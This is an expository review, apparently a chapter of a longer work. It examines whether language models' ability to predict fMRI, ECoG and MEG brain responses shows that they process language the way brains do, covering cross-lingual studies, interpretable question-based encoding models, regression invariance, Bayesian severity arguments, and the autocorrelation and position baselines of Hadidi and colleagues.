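If a model's layers corresponded to stages of processing in the brain, one might expect early layers to match areas near the auditory cortex and deeper layers to match areas that piece together the meaning of sentences and stories. Some earlier fMRI studies reported this pattern. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for it in speakers of three languages. They used fMRI data from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who had each listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for a little over an hour and a half. They averaged the signal within 416 brain parcels and held out whole runs of about ten minutes for testing. They took most of their model activations from mBERT, a 12-layer transformer trained on many languages.

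mBERT predicted activity in largely the same areas for all three languages, so the match doesn't depend on the peculiarities of English. The scores were low, however. Even in the best-predicted large-scale network, the average correlation did not exceed 0.038. The highest scores of all were in the primary auditory cortex, which mainly processes sound. mBERT receives only text, so part of its score there may come from something as simple as the timing of the words.

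The choice of layer made little difference to the score. For most pairs of layers, most parcels showed no significant difference, although the activations changed steadily with depth. Each parcel had a best layer, which was usually the same when the team resampled the participants. But the best layers didn't follow the expected order and differed between languages. Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal areas for English, and in visual areas at the back of the brain for French. GPT-2 gave similar results on the English data. Scores varied more between the layers of Mistral, a larger model, but only in some parts of the brain and again without a clear order.

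Yang and colleagues suggest that the information that matters for the brain score persists from layer to layer. A transformer's early layers already contain a good deal about what each word means, and later layers mostly add to it. A regression can then find the same word meanings at almost any depth, even though the model processes them quite differently from one depth to another.

The *Little Prince* study tested the role of context by comparing mBERT's last layer with FastText, a set of static embeddings. FastText predicted brain responses as well or slightly better in all three languages, which seems to contradict the podcast study, where GPT-2's contextual embeddings beat static ones. But FastText and mBERT differ in much more than their use of context. Within mBERT, the last layer did better than the model's own static embeddings, and in 46 of the 416 parcels it predicted some variation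 that the static embeddings could not. The reverse was not true in any parcel. Context therefore improves the predictions, though not enough to beat a good set of static embeddings across the whole brain. The test also limited how much context could help, because mBERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and *The Little Prince* has simple sentences and a straightforward plot.

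Finally, the team checked whether either of two properties of the layers could explain the small differences in their brain scores. One was average surprisal, calculated from each layer's activations. The other was intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activations vary, which is lower when the model compresses information more. Surprisal fell with depth and dropped sharply at the last layer, while intrinsic dimensionality peaked at the tenth. The brain scores followed neither curve. This counts against explanations based on prediction or compression, but only weakly, because there are just 12 layers and their scores are so alike. The surprisal curve is also hard to interpret, because the team calculated it for every layer using the output step that mBERT had learned for its last one.

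These results don't necessarily contradict the finding by Goldstein and colleagues (2025) that deeper layers of GPT-2 XL match later moments in the brain's response to a word, because fMRI could hardly have detected that order. Goldstein and colleagues found it within single brain areas, where the matches for the first and last layers peaked at most about half a second apart. Yang and colleagues had one image every 2 seconds, and the blood response to each word lasts several seconds. Early and late layers would therefore predict nearly the same signal in a given area and get nearly the same score, as Yang and colleagues found.

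Averaging over parcels also hides differences within them. If one patch of a parcel matches early layers best and its neighbour matches late ones, the average will show no preference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that faster recordings may reveal an order that theirs could not. Their study therefore counts against a fixed map from layers to brain areas, which is one version of the shared-procedure claim, but it provides little evidence about whether processing in the model and the brain follows the same order in time.

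### Thirty-five questions

If brain scores mostly reflect shared content, a plain list of facts about the text should predict brain responses about as well as a model's activations do. Singh, Antonello and colleagues built such a list in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (2025).

The researchers started with 606 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the input mention a specific location?" They wrote some and got others from GPT-4. Language models answered every question for each ten-word stretch of 20 hours of stories. The answers, coded as ones and zeros, replaced activations in an otherwise ordinary encoding model. An automatic procedure then used fMRI data from three people to select 35 questions that predicted brain responses well and didn't duplicate one another. Most of them concern touch, space, numbers, planning, communication, or beliefs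 and values.

The model is easy to interpret. Each voxel has a weight for each question, and its predicted response is the sum of the weights for the questions whose answer is yes, adjusted for the delay in the blood response. A voxel with a large weight for the question about locations should respond more when the story mentions a place. The weights for that question were high in areas that neuroscientists already associated with places.

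On new stories, the 35 questions reached a correlation of 0.097, 13.9% better than an older model with 985 features for each word. The team then tested the questions on held-out data from the same three people and from five others whose data had not been used to choose the questions. The questions outperformed the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, by 12% on average. With only about 75 minutes of training data, they outperformed the best alternative by 43%.

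Part of this advantage comes from the small number of questions. An encoding model with 35 features needs much less data than one with thousands, so the questions' lead should shrink as the data grow, and LLaMA might eventually overtake them. Similar scores also don't show that the two sets of features predict the same part of the brain's response. Checking that would require fitting them together, as Antonello and Huth did with the two layers of GPT-2. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high brain score requires a brain-like procedure. With the amounts of data now available, a list of answers does at least as well as LLaMA, even though it has no layers, doesn't predict the next word, and records only content, not how anyone worked the answers out.

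Language models answer the questions, so the questions are not an independent theory of how people understand language. They may also miss processes that fMRI is too slow to pick up, so Singh and colleagues tried the same questions on ECoG recordings from nine people who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. They answered each question for the current word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last 3 seconds, and added features that describe the sound. This model did roughly as well as GPT-2 XL at many time lags. The comparison is less convincing than the one with LLaMA because the GPT-2 XL model apparently had no sound features.

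In a further experiment, one of the original participants listened to new stories in which each paragraph emphasized one of the 35 topics. For 33 of the questions, brain activity during the matching paragraphs tended to be higher where the weights were higher. The average correlation was only 0.16 across the cortex, but it rose to 0.43 in the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best. The questions therefore seem to identify content the brain responds to, and not just accidents of the original stories.

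### Pictures instead of words

In all of these studies, the people and the models received the same text. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) instead compared people who looked at pictures with a language model that received only captions. Eight people had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 fMRI sessions. Other people had written five captions for each photograph. The researchers gave these captions to MPNet, a transformer that produces one embedding for a whole sentence, and averaged the five embeddings for each photograph.

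The averages predicted brain responses across much of the higher-level visual system, and RSA showed a match in similar areas. The researchers also gave their encoding model new sentences, such as ones about a bearded man smiling at the camera and a beautiful landscape. The model predicted responses to sentences about people in areas that respond to faces and bodies, and responses to sentences about scenery in areas that respond to places. The researchers also fitted a regression in the other direction, from brain activity to embeddings, and used it to search 3.1 million captions for a fitting description of what a person had seen.

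Embeddings of whole captions matched brain responses better than the names of the object categories did, and better than averaged embeddings of the caption's separate words. MPNet must therefore add something useful when it combines the words. It apparently makes little use of their order, since embeddings of scrambled captions had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the originals. The shared content seems to concern what is in the scene and what is happening there, not the grammar of the description.

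This is a clear case of similar content from different procedures. The participants' brains had to work out what was in the scene from light on the retina, whereas MPNet started with words that already named the main things in it, so the two can't have taken the same steps. Some of the later steps may still be alike, such as those that relate a dog to the person walking it. But if a good match can arise when the inputs and most of the processing differ, a good match for sentences doesn't by itself show that a model reads as people do.

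The participants may have been processing language even while looking at pictures. They had to say whether they had seen each picture before, and they may have silently described the pictures to themselves to help them remember. MPNet also had an advantage over models trained only on ordinary text. It had extra training on captions from the same collection of photographs, which taught it to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of one picture. Other sentence-embedding models did about as well, but they may have had similar training.

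Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, approached the same question by looking for brain areas that respond to a concept however it is presented. They used fMRI data from 17 people who saw 180 concepts in three formats: in a sentence, in a cloud of related words, and next to a picture. For each voxel, they calculated the average response to every concept in each format, which gave three lists of 180 numbers. They defined the voxel's semantic consistency as the average correlation between these lists. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats has high consistency.

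The team then tested 15 models, some trained on text alone and some on text and images. Across 360 brain areas, an area's consistency correlated at 0.79 with how well the models predicted its responses to sentences, at 0.74 for word clouds, and at only 0.17 for pictures. The correlation for pictures was low mainly because some visual areas respond predictably to images without responding consistently to concepts. One region low in the temporal lobe is involved in vision and responds little to language. Even there, the models did better on voxels with higher consistency (a correlation of 0.33), while a voxel's preference for language made no difference (0.01).

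The models' success extends to a region that takes little part in language. This is hard to explain if they match the brain only because both process language, and easier to explain if both have information about the concepts themselves. However, the concept word appeared in every format, including next to the pictures, and participants had to think about its meaning. Some of the consistency may therefore come from reading the same word three times. Consistent voxels could also be easier to predict because they are less noisy, but the overall pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the noise ceiling.

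### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, and for different tasks, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. This would explain in general terms why a system trained only on text has so much in common with the visual areas of a brain. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same thing. A network that learns enough from either photographs or sentences will have to represent something about the objects they describe.

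Huh and colleagues mainly compared artificial networks with one another. They checked whether two networks place the same items close together, which is similar in spirit to RSA. They expect larger networks and more varied training to make networks' representations more alike, partly because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. Their hypothesis concerns only the representations that networks end up with, so it doesn't require the networks to compute in the same way. An image network and a language model, for example, take different inputs and often have different architectures. If the hypothesis extends to brains, it would explain shared content without requiring a shared procedure.

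López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies to see whether networks and brains approach the same representation. They reasoned that, if so, whatever brings networks closer to one another should also bring them closer to the brain. The evidence was most consistent for training on several kinds of data, such as text and images together. Larger models usually matched the brain better, but one study found that this advantage shrank or reversed after controlling for the length of the activations. Results for training on more tasks were also mixed. One study of 25 models found that extra training to follow instructions improved the match by an average of 6%, while another found no significant benefit among models of the same size.

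López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally, but not uniformly, support the hypothesis. They judged each study's support qualitatively because the methods were too varied for a common scale. The support is also not very specific to the hypothesis, since Antonello and Huth's explanation makes much the same predictions. Under their explanation, broader training should produce more features useful for many tasks, and so raise brain scores, even without a single representation on which everything converges. Of the 25 studies, 22 used encoding models, whose scores can show that two systems share some content but not that they arrange it in the same geometry.

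A more demanding test would match two systems by their geometry alone, without using any information about which items correspond. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies this idea to brain recordings, but it does so to recover a space that different brains share, and it uses comparisons with artificial models only as a check.

If the hypothesis is right, a match with the brain is also weaker evidence that human text has made a model human-like. Any capable enough learner would represent the world in much the same way, even one that had never read human writing. A language model would resemble the brain because both have learned about the same world, but it could still reason about that world in ways that no human does.

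## The case that a good prediction shows little about likeness

Some critics object to how researchers reason from brain scores, however high the scores are. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a claim they think the field can accept: if a model does what people do, it will correlate with their behaviour or brain activity. Some researchers find that a model predicts brain activity and conclude that it does what people do. This reverses the claim, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Rain makes streets wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a burst pipe would also explain it.

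The inference fails for brains because very different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Someone who knew only how the clockwork one worked might reason that the other must also need winding, since it tells the time too.

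The clocks match only on the outside, whereas an encoding model uses activity inside both systems. Guest and Martin answer that brain recordings are still only data. The recordings can support or undermine a proposed mechanism, but someone has to propose one first. Opening the clocks would show whether they work alike only if the observer looked at the right parts. A sensor that picked up anything changing once a second would detect a match between the clocks even if their mechanisms differed.

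Guest and Martin also accuse the field of applying its rule only when the result is welcome. If correlating with human data showed that a model works as people do, a model that clearly works differently couldn't correlate with human data. But image-recognition networks correlate with human data and clearly work differently. An engineer can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person notices, and the network will label it a gibbon. Researchers usually respond that the network needs improving, and they continue to treat its successful predictions as evidence that it works as people do.

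Brain scores are more useful for ruling out a likeness between a model and the brain than for confirming one. If a model that works like the brain should predict brain activity, then a model that repeatedly fails to predict it probably doesn't work like the brain, provided that the recordings are good enough to reveal a match.

It is less clear how many researchers commit the fallacy. Guest and Martin quote published sentences, mostly about vision, and acknowledge that some researchers hedge with "may" or describe their results as correlations. Schrimpf and colleagues are similarly cautious when they write of "viable hypotheses". *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies the argument to language and states the acceptable inference, which is that if other evidence makes a network a plausible model of cognition, we should expect it to behave in human-like ways. *Multiple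 Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that one can accept multiple realizability and still think that neural networks matter to psychology and linguistics.

### Tests that a wrong theory would fail

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a related complaint, mainly about models of vision, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). They argue that benchmarks rank networks by how well the networks predict responses to large collections of photographs, without testing any hypothesis about why the predictions succeed. They want severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

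People recognize objects mainly by shape, while many image networks rely heavily on texture. In ordinary photographs the two go together, since things shaped like cats are usually furry. A network that detects fur can therefore predict activity in a brain area that responds to a cat's shape. A picture of a cat with elephant skin would separate shape from texture, but a benchmark made of ordinary photographs contains few such pictures. In language experiments, a model could similarly predict brain activity by tracking the timing of words or a sentence's position in a passage, even if the brain area responds to something else.

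RSA is open to the same problem. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed in 2022 that two systems encoding different features can have matching geometries for one set of items but not another. The result depends on which items the researcher chooses.

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reply that the failures of today's networks don't refute neural networks in general. On their view, a network is a way of stating a hypothesis precisely enough to test it on any input, and a network that fails can be replaced by a better one. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it also limits what a success can show. If neural networks can express almost any hypothesis about the brain, then a high score for GPT-2 XL supports, at most, the hypothesis that GPT-2 XL expresses, and researchers still have to work out what that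 is.

### What a regression leaves out

Simple algebra shows how little a regression reveals about a model's procedure. Let X be a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each number in the activation. With a list of weights w, the predictions are Xw. Now mix the columns, so that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, in such a way that the mixing can be undone. In matrix terms, this replaces X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix. For any weights w,

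Xw = (XA)(A⁻¹w)

The mixed activations can therefore produce every prediction that the original activations can, with the weights A⁻¹w in place of w, and the reverse also holds. Ordinary least squares, which is regression without a penalty, picks the possible prediction closest to the measured responses, so it picks the same one in both cases. The predictions for new sentences also agree, as long as there are enough training sentences to determine the weights uniquely.

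Suppose one system represents how concrete a sentence is with a number a, and how emotional it is with a number b. A second system represents only the sum a + b and the difference a − b. If a voxel's response is 3a + b, both systems predict it equally well, because 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b.

Ridge regression is a little more discriminating, because its penalty depends on the size of the weights. If a researcher multiplies one feature by 10, a weight a tenth as large gives the same prediction and a hundredth of the penalty, so ridge regression favours features that vary a lot. But it still gives the same predictions after any rotation, meaning a change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles. If Q is a rotation, the weights Q⁻¹w have the same sum of squares as w, so neither the error nor the penalty changes. In the example, dividing the sum and the difference by √2 gives such a transformation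 (strictly, one that includes a reflection). The weights 3 and 1 become 2√2 and √2, and their squares add up to 10 in both cases. RSA based on distances can't detect a rotation either, since the distance between any two activations stays the same.

The score depends on what a weighted sum can extract from the activations, not on the steps that produced them. A program that looked up GPT-2 XL's activations in a stored table would have the same brain score as GPT-2 XL.

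The score still depends on how a system represents its information. If a voxel responded to the product of a and b, neither system in the example could generally predict it, although both contain the information needed to calculate it. A good score therefore shows that the model has already processed the text into a form from which a weighted sum can predict the brain response.

### How much a high score should change one's mind

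Scientists seldom prove their theories by deduction. They usually infer the best explanation from the evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing measles from a rash that other diseases can also cause. Guest and Martin accept that this kind of inference, called abduction, has the same logical form as the fallacy. They add that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they doubt that the study of brain computation has reached that stage.

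The strength of such an inference depends on how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were false. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Take someone who gives a 50% probability to the claim that a language model and the brain share a procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high brain score has a probability of 0.9 if they do and 0.75 if they don't. After seeing a high score, the person should believe the claim with probability

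(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.55

A more severe test might succeed with probability 0.6 if the procedure is shared and 0.1 if it isn't. The table gives the results for both tests, starting from a 50% probability that the procedure is shared.

| Test (invented numbers) | Chance of success if procedure is shared | Chance of success if not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
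|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain score | 0.9 | 0.75 | 55% | 29% |
| Severe test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |

Passing the severe test is much more informative than getting a good ordinary brain score, although even a model that shares the procedure is less likely to pass it. A poor ordinary brain score would change the person's mind far more than a good one.

High scores on more datasets add little evidence if the datasets are similar. Ten independent high scores would raise the belief to about 86%, as much as one success in the severe test, but scores on similar datasets aren't independent. If a model gets a high score on one only because it shares content with the brain, it will probably get high scores on the others for the same reason.

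Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the most important one is the chance that a model would score well without sharing a procedure with the brain. Some evidence suggests that this chance isn't small. Singh and colleagues' list of 35 questions predicted brain responses at least as well as a language model's activations did. Doerig and colleagues used a model given only captions to make good predictions of brain responses in people looking at photographs. Tuckute and colleagues came closer to a severe test by choosing sentences to raise or lower brain activity. But those sentences came from existing text, so features that usually occur together may still have occurred together in them.

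A literature review written for AI safety researchers similarly found only weak evidence that brains and current vision and language models naturally converge on common representations. It judged experiments that change brain activity to be the strongest part of that evidence. The review gave more weight to the field's heavy reliance on prediction, and to the frequent disagreement between measures of similarity, than to any single negative result. Because its judgement is about representations, the evidence that brains and models share a procedure must be weaker still.

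### Whether hard tasks force similar solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins give a reason to think that high scores would be rare without a real likeness. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they picture every possible setting of a network's parameters as a point in a landscape whose height is the network's performance on a task. If the landscape has one peak, all systems that do well must be near it and therefore alike, but if it has many distant peaks, two systems can do equally well and have little in common. Cao and Yamins argue that a harder task leaves fewer workable solutions, which they call the contravariance principle.

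Their evidence comes from the vision research that inspired Schrimpf and colleagues. The inner layers of object-recognition networks trained without brain data predicted activity in the corresponding visual areas of primates. In a high-level visual area, the networks also did better than models given only the correct category of each object, so the match there involved more than the category. In language, the success of Singh and colleagues' list of questions counts against the argument, so for now it has better support in vision.

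The range of possible solutions also depends on the type of architecture, which Cao and Yamins say one must fix first. Chess is a hard game, for example, but a traditional chess program searches millions of positions a second, while a grandmaster considers a small number of promising moves. Transformers and brains also work under different limits, so a hard task may not lead them to the same solution.

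*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems and offers an answer to the algebra above. Between layers, a neural network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Before that step, a regression can't distinguish a system that stores a and b from one that stores their sum and difference, but afterwards it generally can. If a is 1 and b is −1, the first system is left with 1 and 0 and the second with 0 and 2. Over many inputs, no weighted sum of the first system's numbers will always equal either of the second's.

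Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match linearly both before and after such a step, and the task depends on the step, then the individual units involved must also match, apart from their order and scale. They also prove that, under further conditions, two networks that match at the last compared layer must match at every earlier layer. Both theorems have approximate versions for networks that match imperfectly.

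If the conditions held for brains and language models, a linear match at several successive stages would be much stronger evidence of a shared procedure than a match at one. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it isn't known whether the main conditions hold. The theorem that works backwards requires minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units in any layer, and it assumes that training doesn't produce rare exceptional cases. Yamins and Nayebi think large language models may use more of their capacity than expected, because prediction keeps improving as models get larger, and they suggest testing this by removing units.

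These theorems are hard to apply to language data. They describe networks that match closely, whereas encoding models leave most of the measured brain response unpredicted, and each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. Yamins and Nayebi also find that the result about individual units fails for the running list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, which is what encoding studies usually take as the activation. The result does hold for other parts of each layer. Finally, the theorems apply to two solutions of the same task, so using them here assumes that the brain's language system and the language model solve the same task.

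According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan require an explanatory model to describe the mechanism behind a phenomenon, not only its inputs and outputs. Cao and Yamins relax this requirement. They allow a simplified model to count as an explanation even if its internal structure isn't identical to the brain's, but researchers must still show which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the brain.

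### As close as another person's brain

No two people have the same brain activity, so a perfect match is an unreasonable standard for a model. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should be as close to a person's brain as another person's brain is. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine's conversation could pass for a human's. The new test applies the same idea to internal activity as well as behaviour.

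The researcher chooses a measure of similarity, such as a brain score or RSA, and applies it to pairs of people. She then applies it to the model paired with each person and compares the two sets of values with a statistical test. The model passes if the two sets don't differ significantly and the model isn't systematically further from people than people are from one another.

The standard differs from a noise ceiling based on one person's repeated readings because it also allows for real differences between people. Feather and colleagues report that similarity between brains is typically below that ceiling. By this standard, some vision models are closer to the limit than they had seemed. Feather and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models had not yet reached the standard. That finding and GPT-2 XL's scores of nearly 100% both depend on the dataset and on how researchers estimate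 the limit, so they need not conflict.

The test may be too lenient when the data are poor, because noisy recordings from different people predict one another badly. In Caucheteux and King's MEG data, a language model predicted participants' responses better than other participants' recordings did, but this doesn't mean the model was more human than they were. A small sample also makes it harder to find a significant difference. Feather and colleagues regard these as faults of the datasets and recommend collecting more data. They add that a model could also legitimately predict responses better than individual brains do, by capturing what most people have in common.

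The full test may also be too strict for some purposes. It includes behaviour, so a language model with far more knowledge than any person would fail, even if it processed an ordinary sentence exactly as people do. Feather and colleagues therefore allow separate tests for individual parts of the brain.

They describe the comparison of internal activity as a test of similar algorithms. Whether it tests this depends on the measure, and the algebra above still applies to a linear regression. Our main reason for believing that two people understand a sentence by similar steps is that they have the same kind of brain and learned language in similar ways, and we don't need their scans to predict each other to believe it. We lack this other evidence for a model that predicts a person's scans equally well.

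*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard to vision, then made it stricter. The study compared 47 image and video models with fMRI data from ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second clips. With linear regression, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between brains in almost every visual area. Several models with different architectures and training performed about equally well, so the score did not distinguish between them.

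The team then measured how well each area in one person's brain matched every visual area in another person's brain, which gave a list of scores for each area. They used mainly RSA for this comparison, because linear regression had left too small a gap between the scores of the best models and those of the brains. The lists were very stable from person to person. A model layer that truly resembles an area should produce a similar list, but even top-ranked models often failed to do so, and models with nearly equal ordinary scores differed sharply. Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that claims about similar algorithms need stronger evidence. Their results show that a model can match an area as well as another brain does and still lack that area's usual relations to the rest of the visual system, though they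 don't show how language models would do.

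## Whether the match survives controls for timing, word rate and position

A regression from language model activations can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with understanding language. Brain responses recorded close together in time tend to be alike, and responses also vary with how many words a person has just heard and how far into a passage the person is. The activations contain information about timing, word rate and position, so researchers have tested how well a regression predicts brain activity from these alone, and how much the activations add.

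### Why the choice of test sentences matters

A series of measurements is autocorrelated if measurements close together in time resemble each other more than distant ones do. fMRI recordings are strongly autocorrelated because the blood response to one sentence may still be fading when the next one appears, and because the person's attention, their head position and the scanner all change slowly. Researchers filter out the slowest changes, but the filter used for Pereira2018 removed only fluctuations that took longer than about 200 seconds, while a passage of four sentences lasted about 32 seconds.

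Suppose a person was drowsy while reading a four-sentence passage about a volcano. In one voxel, the responses were −0.4, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.3, where zero is the voxel's average. In a shuffled split, the researchers might train the regression on the first, second and fourth sentences, along with sentences from other passages, and test it on the third. GPT-2 XL's activations for the four sentences are probably similar, because the sentences share a topic and the model receives the earlier ones as context. The regression can then learn that such activations go with low responses, and predict about −0.4 for the third sentence. This is close to the actual −0.5, but only because the person was drowsy during the neighbouring sentences too.

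A contiguous split puts all four sentences in the test set, so the regression isn't trained on any of them. It will predict low responses for them only if similar sentences in other passages also had low responses.

### A baseline without language

To measure how much difference this makes, Hadidi and colleagues at UCLA built a baseline that contains only information about which samples are close together in time, and none about words. In the larger Pereira2018 experiment, each of the 384 sentences gets a list of 384 numbers, one for each sentence. The third sentence of the volcano passage might have 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.25 in the four places reserved for its own passage, and zeros in the other 380. Neighbouring sentences in a passage therefore have similar lists, while sentences from different passages have no nonzero places in common. The team tried 48 amounts of blurring between neighbours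 and kept the best one, to match the choice among GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

Under shuffled splits, the baseline did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, whichever way the team reduced a sentence's tokens to one list of numbers. Replacing Schrimpf and colleagues' unpenalized regression with ridge regression narrowed the gap in Pereira2018, but GPT-2 XL still wasn't significantly better than the baseline on any dataset.

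Under contiguous splits, the baseline necessarily scored zero, because the entries reserved for a held-out passage are all zero in the training data and the regression can't learn weights for them. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell but remained significantly higher than the baseline's.

Two sets of features can have similar scores and still predict different parts of the brain's response. To check this, the team fitted a regression to the baseline and GPT-2 XL together and calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's success the baseline could account for:

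overlap = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the baseline) / R² of GPT-2 XL

R² here is the share of variance that a regression predicts in held-out data. If the baseline predicts 10% of the variance, GPT-2 XL predicts 8%, and the two together predict 11%, then GPT-2 XL adds 1 percentage point to the baseline. That is an eighth of the 8% it predicts alone, so the other 87.5% of its prediction overlaps with the baseline.

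Under shuffled splits, the actual overlap was over 80% in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. GPT-2 XL significantly improved on the baseline in around 20% of voxels in Pereira2018, 30% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the brain regions in Blank2014. The team's first preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), reported separate overlaps of 81.5% and 62.7% for the two Pereira2018 experiments.

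The baseline contains no language, but some of the brain activity it predicts may still be a response to language. Sentences in the same passage usually have related meanings, so part of the similarity between brain responses to them could come from the text. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they object that shuffled splits on these datasets can't separate the effect of the text from slow changes in the recording, so a high score is hard to interpret.

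The choice of split also changed which layers best matched brain responses. In Pereira2018, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best under shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best under contiguous splits. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the team combined the tokens. The order also reversed in Blank2014 for two of the three methods of combining tokens. In Fedorenko2016 it stayed broadly the same, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.61. The studies that used shuffled splits on these datasets reported only the best layer or the last one, so some of them may have drawn conclusions from a layer that did well mainly because it represented neighbouring sentences similarly.

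Contiguous splits also changed how models compared with each other. The team tested 45 models, most of them from the original study. GPT-type models no longer consistently outscored recurrent networks or transformers that use the words on both sides. In the original study, models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. Without the two static embedding models, this held in every comparison under shuffled splits but in only one of nine under contiguous splits. The reported link between a model's skill at predicting the next word and its brain score also disappeared. Static embeddings still scored lower than every contextual model on all three datasets.

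Part of the apparent advantage of GPT-type models in Pereira2018 also came from representing each sentence by the activation of its last token, as Schrimpf and colleagues had done. The last token is a natural summary in a GPT-type model because it is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. In a model that also uses later words, every token can do so, and there is no such reason to choose the last. With the last token, 51.1% of the pairwise comparisons significantly favoured the GPT-type model even under contiguous splits, compared with fewer than 10% when activations were averaged or summed over all the tokens.

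### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits stop a regression from using neighbouring samples to predict the held-out ones, but they don't remove patterns unrelated to meaning. Brain activity may rise steadily during a sentence, or be stronger at the start of every passage than at the end. A regression can learn such a pattern from some passages and use it to predict activity in others.

Hadidi and colleagues therefore made a second baseline from position and word rate. For Pereira2018, it contains each sentence's position in its passage and its word count. For Fedorenko2016, where people read one word at a time, it contains each word's position in its eight-word sentence. For Blank2014, it contains the number of words in each 2-second stretch of the story and a signal that rises at the start and then levels off.

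This baseline accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL predicted in each dataset. The untrained model did not significantly improve on it in any voxel, electrode or region. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that untrained transformers do well because their architecture is somewhat brain-like. On these datasets, it is enough that a transformer's activations contain information about length and position even when its weights are random.

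Feghhi and colleagues explain how GPT-2's activations come to reflect a sentence's length and position. Inside each layer, GPT-2 applies a function that reduces most negative numbers almost to zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, so random inputs that average zero produce outputs with a positive average. If a researcher adds up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, longer sentences therefore get larger totals. GPT-2 also adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its place in the text. In an untrained model these lists are random, but each place always gets the same list, so sentences at the same point in different passages end up with similar activations.

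The match between model and brain is harder to explain with simple features when the model is trained. For the Pereira2018 dataset, the team added static GloVe embeddings to position and sentence length because the embeddings improved predictions. They used only position and word rate for the other two datasets, where the embeddings didn't help. The table shows how much of GPT-2 XL's predictive performance each baseline accounts for.

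| Dataset | Overlap with the autocorrelation baseline (shuffled splits) | Overlap with simple features (contiguous splits) | Where GPT-2 XL still adds something (contiguous splits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | over 80% | over 85% (position, length and GloVe) | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | over 50% | over 80% (position) | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% (position and word rate) | no regions |

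Hadidi and colleagues got similar results with RoBERTa-Large, a recurrent model called RWKV and a Llama model. They conclude that all these models predict much the same features of the brain's response.

Not all of the match in the third column is spurious. GloVe contains information about what words mean, so its part of the overlap in Pereira2018 is real shared content, though of a simple kind. Position can also carry information related to meaning. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, which the researchers who first reported it interpreted as a sign that the person was building up the sentence's meaning. If so, a model that tracks the growing meaning and a feature that counts words would both predict the rise, and the calculation would assign everything they share to the word count.

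The comparison also disadvantages large models, because a few hundred noisy samples are too few to estimate GPT-2 XL's 1,600 weights well, while position and length need only a handful of weights. The team gave the small feature sets their own penalty in the joint regression and corrected for cases where adding features made predictions worse, but they acknowledge that overfitting remains a concern. In Blank2014, GPT-2 XL predicts so little that the overlap is a ratio of two very small numbers, so "nearly 100%" isn't a precise estimate.

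### How far the criticism reaches

After reading a preprint of the paper, Nastase (2025) warned in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* against taking these results as a verdict on the whole field. He calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain mistakes in earlier work, but expects some readers to conclude that encoding models are useless. Nastase is a neuroscientist who has worked with Hasson's group on the podcast studies, so he has a stake in the question.

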